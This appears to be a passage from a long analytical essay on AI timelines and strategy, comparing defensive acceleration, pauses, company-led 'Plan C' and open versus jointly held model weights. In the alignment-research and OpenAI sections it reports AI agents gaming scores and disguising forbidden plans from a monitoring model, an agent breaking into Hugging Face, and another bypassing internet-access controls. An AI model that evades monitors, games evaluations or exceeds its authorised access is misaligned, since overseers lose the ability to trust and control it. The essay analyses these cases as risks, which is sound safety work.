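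Buildings change slowly even when everyone agrees on what to do. Buterin compares clean air to the clean water of the nineteenth century. After the stench of the Thames drove Parliament to act, London's main sewers took from 1859 to about 1875 to build. Ventilation equipment typically lasts 15 to 20 years, so if owners improve it only when it wears out, they will upgrade about 5 to 7 percent of buildings in the first year. Portable air cleaners are much quicker to install, but the trials in care homes give little reason to rely on the weaker ones.

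Software can change faster, at least when one company controls it. Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent a common and dangerous type of memory error. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that these errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Most organisations have older code and fewer engineers than Google, so they may take longer.

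| Defence | Past example | Time taken | Finish date for a similar effort begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine with a familiar design | Covid | 11 months to the first doses, 2 years to reach half the world | December 2027 to the end of 2028 |
| Safer code in one company's product | Android | 5 years | 2032 |
| Rebuilding a city's infrastructure | London's sewers | 16 years | 2043 |
| Vaccine against a difficult parasite | Malaria | 34 years | 2061 |

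If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, d/acc has time for most of what Buterin wants, including gradually replacing ventilation in buildings. If general AI arrives in October 2032, as Metaculus forecasts, large companies could have much safer software by then, but only about 29 to 38 percent of buildings would have new ventilation at the normal rate of replacement. If AI surpasses top experts in late 2027, defenders will have to rely mostly on what already exists or is nearly ready, such as masks, automatic software updates and some vaccines.

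AI will also help to build the defences, so past lead times may overstate how long they will take. Software defences could be built far faster. In the 2000s, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of work on proofs for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Claude then cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If so, writing proofs may soon stop being the slow part of making software secure. Specifying what the software should do, installing it and replacing old machines will still take time. AI can do even less to shorten a trial that must follow people through several winters, such as the three-year trial of far-ultraviolet lamps.

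Unfinished defences can still save lives. A city that cleans the air only in its hospitals is safer than one that doesn't clean it anywhere. Some of the danger comes from people using existing models, so these defences would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, a 25 percent chance of arriving around 2033, and a 25 percent chance of arriving much later. A defence that takes five years would then be ready in time in half of the cases, which is a very good reason to fund it but not enough to rely on it.

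### Can alignment research keep up?

Grimes wanted a/acc to make alignment research grow so fast that nobody would have to slow AI down. That requires AI to help alignment research at least as much as it helps capabilities research. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI models could help alignment researchers the way they already help the people building the next models. An August study offers the best evidence so far.

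Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems that researchers can already measure. The target models

- agreed with users' false beliefs,
- complied with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak,
- followed instructions hidden in the data they were processing,
- sought power through covert or harmful actions,
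- stated things they knew to be false,
- made claims that their source didn't support,
- let a person's demographic group influence what they wrote,
- revealed private information,
- exploited loopholes in their goals, or
- hid their uncertainty.

For each problem, four AI agents surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted its score for the others to build on. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

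Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model told the truth in 40 percent of cases before training and 85 percent afterwards, the method closed 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent (45 of 60 percentage points). The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. An agent therefore couldn't score well by excelling on an easy test and ignoring the rest.

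Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is impressive because a method fitted only to the original tests would probably have failed on new ones.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the six people who worked on it closed 20 percent on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150.

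The contest was unfair to the people, who couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher with a second attempt might have fixed this. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of three points, the best would score about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

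More surprisingly, the agents did no better in 30 runs that started with a human idea than in runs where they chose their own direction. If people can't yet improve on what the agents try, more agents may be a better investment than more people, at least for problems with a clear score. That makes a thousandfold increase in the number of experiments more plausible.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for scores on Petri, an automated tool that puts models through difficult conversations, and the final scores also came from Petri. Full alignment training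 covers many problems besides these ten, so Sonnet 5 matched only part of what that training does.

The monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. The monitor was the same model as the agents, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, though a later model might not.

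The main limitation is that the agents need something to measure. Nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has noticed, and a dangerous failure may appear only in more capable models. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked for days. One result took 150 half-hour training runs, or about three days of computing. The same computing time would allow only one test of a failure that takes three days to appear. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

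That difference could be large. If AI makes people's own work 12 times as fast and experiments take up half the time in capability research, capability research goes 1.8 times as fast. If experiments take up 80 percent of the time in alignment research, alignment research goes only 1.2 times as fast. Two goals that were each ten years away would then be 5.4 and 8.2 years away, so the capability would arrive nearly three years before the alignment. More money for alignment would help if researchers could run the long experiments side by side, but not if each experiment had to wait for the results of the last.

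More hopefully for a/acc, Halstead suggested in the AI Futures Project's August update that alignment might become the bottleneck for automating coding. An AI that misreports its results is less useful, so a company might be unable to make AI much more capable without first making it more honest. The synchronisation Grimes wants would then happen without anyone enforcing it. But a company needs honesty mainly where it can catch lies. An AI that behaved perfectly under inspection could speed up research enormously and still be dangerous once nobody could inspect its work.

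### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits both views. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed the controls on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused further training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

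This was a clear alignment failure at a company with strong commercial reasons to avoid one. It also supports Halstead's suggestion, because OpenAI lost a product to misalignment. But the delay was short. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. According to the blog post *2027* (2026), OpenAI rated that model "High" for its ability to improve AI. OpenAI might have fixed the problem in those two months, or it might have only contained it. Losing two weeks of training reduces a year's progress by about 4 percent, while the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would increase it by 90 percent.

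Laboratories rarely publish how much of their staff or computing power goes to alignment. The best-known promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, partly by building an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

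Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, alignment research would have received less than "20 percent" suggests, because the promise was for a share of the company's 2023 computing power. If the company's computing power grew fivefold each year, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be 0.16 percent of the total three years later. A pledge meant to help alignment research keep pace with capabilities should be for a share of future computing power.

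Another crude measure is the share of AI papers that are about safety. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker found 533 safety papers from 2021 among 35,000 to 47,000 AI papers in total, or 1.1 to 1.5 percent. They admit that counting money or employees would be better, and the field has changed a great deal since 2021.

### Does alignment research speed up AI?

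Hobbhahn and Räuker write mainly about how alignment research can itself make AI more capable, which is a more awkward problem for a/acc. Researchers who work with the largest models may discover better ways to train them. Even if a method is kept secret, rivals can benefit from learning that it is possible and worth copying. A model that does what people ask is also easier to sell, which attracts money for the next one.

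Hobbhahn and Räuker describe four attitudes to accelerating AI. Some people think anything that brings powerful AI closer is bad. Others accept some acceleration as a side effect, because they think aligned methods will spread only if they perform well. A third group wants careful organisations to lead the field so they can decide who gets access. The fourth welcomes acceleration because it expects to solve alignment in time. Hobbhahn and Räuker find none of the first three clearly superior, and say most effective altruists reject the fourth.

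On timing alone, a project is worth doing if it brings alignment forward by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. If it advances alignment by six months and dangerous AI by one month, the gap between them shrinks by five months. A project that only makes current models more pleasant to use could easily fail this test. Work on detecting hidden deception would probably pass, though it might also help companies trust their AIs with more of the research.

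A thousandfold increase in safety research could itself speed up AI capabilities. It would turn 533 safety papers into 533,000. If each advanced capabilities only a tenth as much as an ordinary paper, together they would contribute more than the whole field did in 2021. A common reply is that safety research is too small to affect the speed of the whole field. That was reasonable when it made up about one paper in a hundred, but it would no longer hold after such an increase. So the more seriously someone takes Grimes's number, the more it matters which alignment research they fund.

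The automated researchers raise the same problem. Anthropic has published the software that runs them, and a system that searches for ways to raise scores on honesty tests could probably do the same for coding tests. Leading companies may already have such tools, so publication may help smaller safety groups more than them.

Measuring the acceleration could add to it if the details are published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly because describing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He admitted that the secrecy makes METR's work harder to check and that the information is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the secrecy serves safety.

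### What waiting would cost

Accelerationists object that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented and let someone else take the lead. A year's delay would cause the same number of deaths whether powerful AI is due in 2027 or 2050, but the extra year would be more useful in 2027. It could allow a year of alignment research and a first round of vaccines, while by 2050 most of the defences might already be in place. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for delay, provided that people use the time.

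A false alarm would also do harm. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, a long pause starting in 2027 would hold back AI that is still two decades from being able to replace most professionals. Patients would miss out on treatments, and the public might ignore the next warning. This is a strong reason to give any pause an end date, but only a weak argument against preparing for one.

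The argument about losing the lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. If American companies now advance 1.9 times as fast as before and Chinese ones don't speed up, the gap will grow to about 18 months within a year. The Americans could then stop for almost 11 months and still be seven months ahead. But Chinese companies will probably also use AI to speed up their research, and stealing a method could close the gap almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. In that case, racing ahead would mostly help both countries reach the danger sooner.

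### What each position must believe about timing

Supporters of e/acc can ignore the forecasts only if they think that alignment will come with ordinary product development or that powerful AI isn't very dangerous. If they just expect powerful AI to arrive late, they should still consider how likely it is to arrive early. If superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029, it would have the same chance of arriving before most of Buterin's physical defences were finished.

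Advocates of a slowdown have to believe that companies and governments can agree before the critical point, and that they will make good use of the time they gain. Christiano wants a pause to last until both alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz. That is a better target than a fixed number of months, but someone has to decide when companies have reached it. People who expect general AI in 2050 have less reason to pause now and more reason to build the institutions a later pause would need.

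For a/acc to work without a slowdown, alignment research has to speed up as much as capability research, including on failures that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues show that this is plausible for failures with good tests, but give reasons to doubt it for the rest, which probably include the most dangerous ones. The difference in speed matters more to a/acc than the date, because if alignment keeps falling further behind, a later date would only widen the gap.

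Without a slowdown, d/acc needs until about the Metaculus date to prepare software and considerably longer to prepare buildings. A two-year soft pause could delay AI's arrival from late 2027 to late 2029, which is still too early for a project as slow as Android's. It could also delay arrival from 2032 to 2034, by which time 39 to 52 percent of buildings would have new ventilation. The soft pause is therefore more useful if AI arrives at a moderate speed than if it arrives next year, especially since the chips that would enforce it would take years to spread. If Lifland and colleagues are right, Buterin would need a pause that governments can start with the hardware they already have.

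## Should powerful AI be widely held or kept in few hands?

Supporters of building defences early disagree about who should hold the most powerful AI in the meantime. Some want to limit it to one country or a few careful companies, since every additional owner might misuse it. Buterin fears both wide access and concentrated control, and wants no single organisation to have a decisive advantage.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

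Bostrom made the most general case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for helpful technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have so far avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that nobody can un-invent a technology.

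Bostrom's main example is an easy atomic bomb. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial operation to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. He imagines that anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter people who were willing to die, and no government could ban glass and metal.

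Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably make governments cooperate. Among billions of people, a few would also destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

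A calculation shows why Bostrom ends up considering near-total surveillance. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the easy bomb. If the police stop 99 percent of them, ten cities are still destroyed every year. To keep the expected number of successes down to one a century, the police would have to stop 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts. Officers who wait for a tip or a suspicious purchase can't come close to that rate. Bostrom gives the "freedom tag" that Buterin objects to as an example of something that might reach it, because the tag would alert human officers when someone seemed to be building a weapon.

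Bostrom argued that people might one day have to choose between something like the tag and destruction. They could face that choice if an AI model could guide almost anyone through making a pandemic virus. He didn't recommend introducing the tag now, and he recognised that it could make a tyranny permanent.

Bostrom's argument is sound if such a weapon exists and nothing protects people against it. Buterin's programme aims to provide that protection. If good air filters and vaccines keep each outbreak small, police don't need to stop every attack. If these defences fail, Bostrom's argument holds. But it supports an authority that can stop everyone, including AI companies, and gives no reason to trust one of those companies with the job.

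### Aschenbrenner's decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who built one of the economic models of growth and risk, would trust the United States with powerful AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI would soon automate AI research, quickly leading to superintelligence that would transform both science and weapons. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army in a ground war of about 100 hours. He thought a lead of a few years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, so a dictatorship that built it first might rule the world indefinitely.

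Aschenbrenner therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much better and expected the government to take charge of the effort. The lead would also help with alignment, because a country could spend six months making its AI safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Once China saw that it couldn't win, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits in return for limits on its own AI.

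Aschenbrenner's argument is a serious one about safety as well as power, because a close race leaves little time to be careful. But it depends on China waiting for the offer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government that saw a rival approaching such dominance would sabotage the project first, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. A more decisive lead would therefore give China more reason to prevent it.

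Aschenbrenner also has little time left to build a lead. In November 2026 he told investors in his AI fund that he expects superintelligence in 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimated that in August Chinese companies were about seven months behind. Those companies may also be able to steal technology they can't develop themselves.

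### Plan C

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends a plan that relies on companies instead. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
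4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

In Buterin's summary, the careful companies stop only their own work. Some press accounts say the leader would impose a halt on the whole world, which would be a far more aggressive plan.

Alexander prefers a pause that every government and company accepts, which he calls Plan A, to this plan. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and he worries that some people are promoting it in a way that would ruin this plan as a fallback. He calls their strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters tell worried employees to resign, and worried companies and countries to stop, whatever anyone else does. Alexander argues in *Against SURA* that if they succeed, the companies still racing will be the ones that care least about safety.

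Many people inside the laboratories reason the same way. Fortune (2026) describes the theory that their own company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely, because no rival would act as responsibly. Fortune was reporting on the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said but kept his job.

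Whether Hubinger or Coxon made the better choice depends partly on how likely quitting is to start a wider pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if it does and 40 percent if a careless company does. The overall risk is then 30 percent. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 40 percent, unless its departure persuades everyone to pause, in which case the risk falls to 10 percent. Dropping out is therefore safer if it has more than a one in three chance of bringing about the pause. If the careful company's presence also makes its rivals hurry, raising the overall risk of racing from 30 to 35 percent, that chance only needs to be more than one in six.

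Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that public resignations obviously work, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's reason is good only if his company would be safer than its rivals, and its employees are badly placed to judge that.

Companies also have options besides racing or dropping out. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one laboratory stop its capability research on its own terms, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. In a two-month trial, the laboratory would lose at most about two months of its lead and learn whether its rivals will respond. Alexander would prefer companies to promise in advance to pause if others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that such promises aren't necessarily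 easier to obtain, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin published his reply on 28 November 2026, with only "medium confidence" in it. His main objection comes from Alexander's own essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people, and those who use only symmetric weapons win by luck. Honest debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right.

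Buterin considers racing for a lead a symmetric weapon, one that works as well for bad actors as for good ones. He says Plan C differs in tone from the openly nationalist case for American dominance but calls for almost identical actions. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as possible so that the bad side can't get there first. He thinks many conflicts set one reasonable ideal against another, and that a group sure of its own goodness can do terrible harm by leaving no room for the other side.

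Alexander's partial answer is that speed helps careful and careless companies alike, but a careful company would use its lead for safety research, while a careless one would use it to sell more AI. SURA also has a problematic asymmetry, because only worried people will quit, leaving the laboratories to people who aren't worried.

Buterin's other objections are more practical. According to EconoTimes, he says Plan C assumes that people can align a superintelligence and separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and that the leader can keep control under the pressure of a race. If several companies followed the plan, each might treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, which would put them in an arms race even though they all wanted safety.

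Alexander accepts part of this. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that a pause among the most safety-minded companies is only his second choice and grants that they might fail to agree on one. That risk is large, because if the plan needs four companies and each has an independent 80 percent chance of joining the pause and sticking to it, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent. One defector could ruin the pause, which can last only until the nearest company outside the agreement catches up. The others may have seven months if that company is Chinese, but they have only two if it is an American rival two months behind.

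The leader also has to know how far behind the others are, or it can't tell when the last moment has come. OpenAI has begun to publish figures that could help. In December 2026 it released its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and suggested it as part of a common measure of progress. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* reports that OpenAI also said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a company can't be sure its rivals will take similar precautions. A common measure would make Plan C easier to carry out, but it would help an agreed pause at least as much.

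### Who would check the leader?

A company that sells its best model has millions of customers who notice when something goes wrong. A company following Plan C would keep its most powerful model to itself at the most dangerous time, and would depend on its own staff, its government and any evaluators it let in to notice problems. That may be too few people, since Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first noticed the July break-in.

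The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk. He thinks several competing closed companies are already much safer than one, and that open weights add further protection. He also wants the AI community to check each member's models with models from other members. This would work best if the models failed in different ways, which is doubtful when developers train them on such similar data.

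A government could check the leader with more authority than a rival could. It could also take the leader over, and then a single institution would have both the army and the superintelligence. Alexander and Aschenbrenner can reply that a democratic government has courts, elections and a free press, but these protect its own citizens best. Buterin complains that large AI companies' plans for sharing their gains also focus on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, so a programme that was fair within the United States could leave out the other 96 percent.

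Even a successful leader might not stay in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that the laboratories have no good plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence, even if it is aligned. The only alternative he knows of to handing over control is not to build it. OpenAI said in its December statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. If Mowshowitz is right, whether few or many people hold AI matters only for AI that people can still direct.

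### How far open models trail closed ones

Open weights are the most direct way to spread AI. E/acc's supporters favour them, while Grimes wanted high barriers around superhuman AI. Buterin is closer to e/acc on this point. He sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere because they weaken the advantage of closed companies and give more people defensive tools. Unlike e/acc's supporters, he doesn't expect spreading AI to be enough to keep people safe.

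In September 2026, the best open models were clearly behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, the highest of any model. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The next two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44. Earlier that month, before two new Claude models came out, the highest closed score had been 53, less than seven points above MiMo.

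Points on an index don't translate directly into months. But the three best open models are all Chinese, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of a seven-month lag is a reasonable guess for open models too. Defenders would then have about seven months between when a closed company could do something dangerous and when anyone could. That is long enough to update most phones and browsers, but probably not to test and distribute a new vaccine.

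The lag between closed and open models gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't keep a dangerous ability restricted for good. If a closed model could design a pandemic virus in January, an open model could probably do the same by August, unless progress slowed or someone stopped its developers. Keeping today's best model closed is therefore useful mainly if people use the extra months to work on defence.

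Plan C might lengthen the lag. Developers can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission, but Buterin says he has a hard time taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously. If the leader stopped selling access to its best model, rivals couldn't train on new answers from it and would have to find more of the improvements themselves.

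### What if a few users can cause a catastrophe?

Suppose ten people would use a new model to try to start a pandemic. If a company keeps the model closed and vets its users, it might catch nine of them. If it publishes the weights, all ten can use the model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing would then have to make each attack ten times less likely to succeed to keep the risk of a pandemic as low as it was with the closed model.

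That is conceivable for software, because thousands of organisations could use the open model to search their own code for flaws, including software that no large company examines. It is very unlikely for engineered viruses, because an open model doesn't give a poor country a vaccine factory. Distributing the finished vaccine would protect people much better than distributing the model that designed it.

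Naam accepts a limit of this kind. He says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself" could pose a material risk of extinction. This condition is too narrow, because a model that can't do anything dangerous alone could still help a small group kill billions of people. He also argues that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed controls bring their own risk of totalitarianism. Both points are true, but someone still has to compare the risk of totalitarianism with the risk from the model.

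Recent events in cryptography show how a lead for closed AI models can help. In December 2026, three American government bodies issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz warns that AI's unexpected abilities may have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models don't have a large lead. If a closed company is the first to find a way to break widely used encryption, it can protect the public by warning everyone before criminals find it too. But the company could instead choose to say nothing and read other people's messages.

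Restricting open weights also has practical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #178*, the White House considered banning Chinese open models in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Criminals could still have downloaded the model despite a ban that American hospitals would have obeyed. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models, and how it would affect countries that don't want to depend on foreign companies.

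A ban would be more realistic for the few truly dangerous models if it applied before release, since only a small number of companies can train them. China would have to enforce the same rule on its own developers. Governments might agree more easily on a delay than on a permanent ban. They could let companies publish a model's weights only after defenders had used an equally capable closed model for, say, a year. A delay would suit software better than biology, where a year may not be enough.

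### Holding AI jointly

Buterin also suggests ways to share control of a powerful model without giving everyone a copy. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight alongside open models and distributed defences. In his proposed "transparent sandbox", several countries would each physically hold part of a model's weights.

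A large model processes text in a series of layers, so one simple version would divide the layers. Data centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil could each run a third, passing the results from one to the next. None of the three could run the model alone, and any of them could stop it. If each link took 80 milliseconds, every word or part of a word would take 240 milliseconds, so the model would produce about four a second. This would be tolerable for important research but far too slow for most businesses.

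A more secure version would hide the weights themselves. For each weight, the two countries would each store a random-looking number, and the two numbers would add up to the real weight. A weight of 0.42, for example, might be stored as 5.31 in one country and −4.89 in the other. If the random numbers were chosen suitably, neither country could learn anything about the weight from its own number. But running a model in this form takes much longer.

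Splitting the weights works only if nobody kept a complete copy, which is hard to guarantee because the company that trained the model would normally have had all of it. The participating governments would also have to stay independent of one another. The split would protect people against a greedy company or a government that wanted the model for itself, but not if the model gave harmful advice that looked harmless to all three countries.

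Cryptographic checks could help with the related problem of a company that shows inspectors one model and secretly runs another. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the model the inspectors tested, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show that it came from that model, without revealing the weights. Producing such proofs for a large model still takes far more computing than running it, so companies might be able to prove only a sample of answers. The proofs also wouldn't show whether the inspectors were right to approve the model.

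| Who holds the model | Who can cut off a dangerous user | Who can stop the holder from abusing it |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The company | Its staff, evaluators and government |
| Several competing companies | Each company, though the user may go to another | The same people, and rivals with similar AI |
| Several countries, each with part of the weights | Any of the countries | Any of the countries |
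| Anyone, through open weights | Nobody | Other people with the same model, if they can defend themselves |

Split weights come closest to satisfying both Bostrom and Buterin, because someone can stop a dangerous user and nobody can use the model alone. However, they cover only the models that governments agree to split. A country could still train its own superintelligence in secret, so joint control also needs a way to find and stop such projects.

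Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Alexander calls the plan a wish list rather than a prediction. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the most common objections are that America would never agree and that China wouldn't either.

Both governments have a reason to agree, since neither can be sure of winning and each would be in great danger if the other won. Inspectors would have to detect large secret projects, and each government would have to believe that the inspectors weren't spying for the other. Buterin would also want the inspectors' powers to be as narrow as those of the three bodies in his soft pause, to keep an agency created to prevent a dangerous monopoly from becoming one itself.
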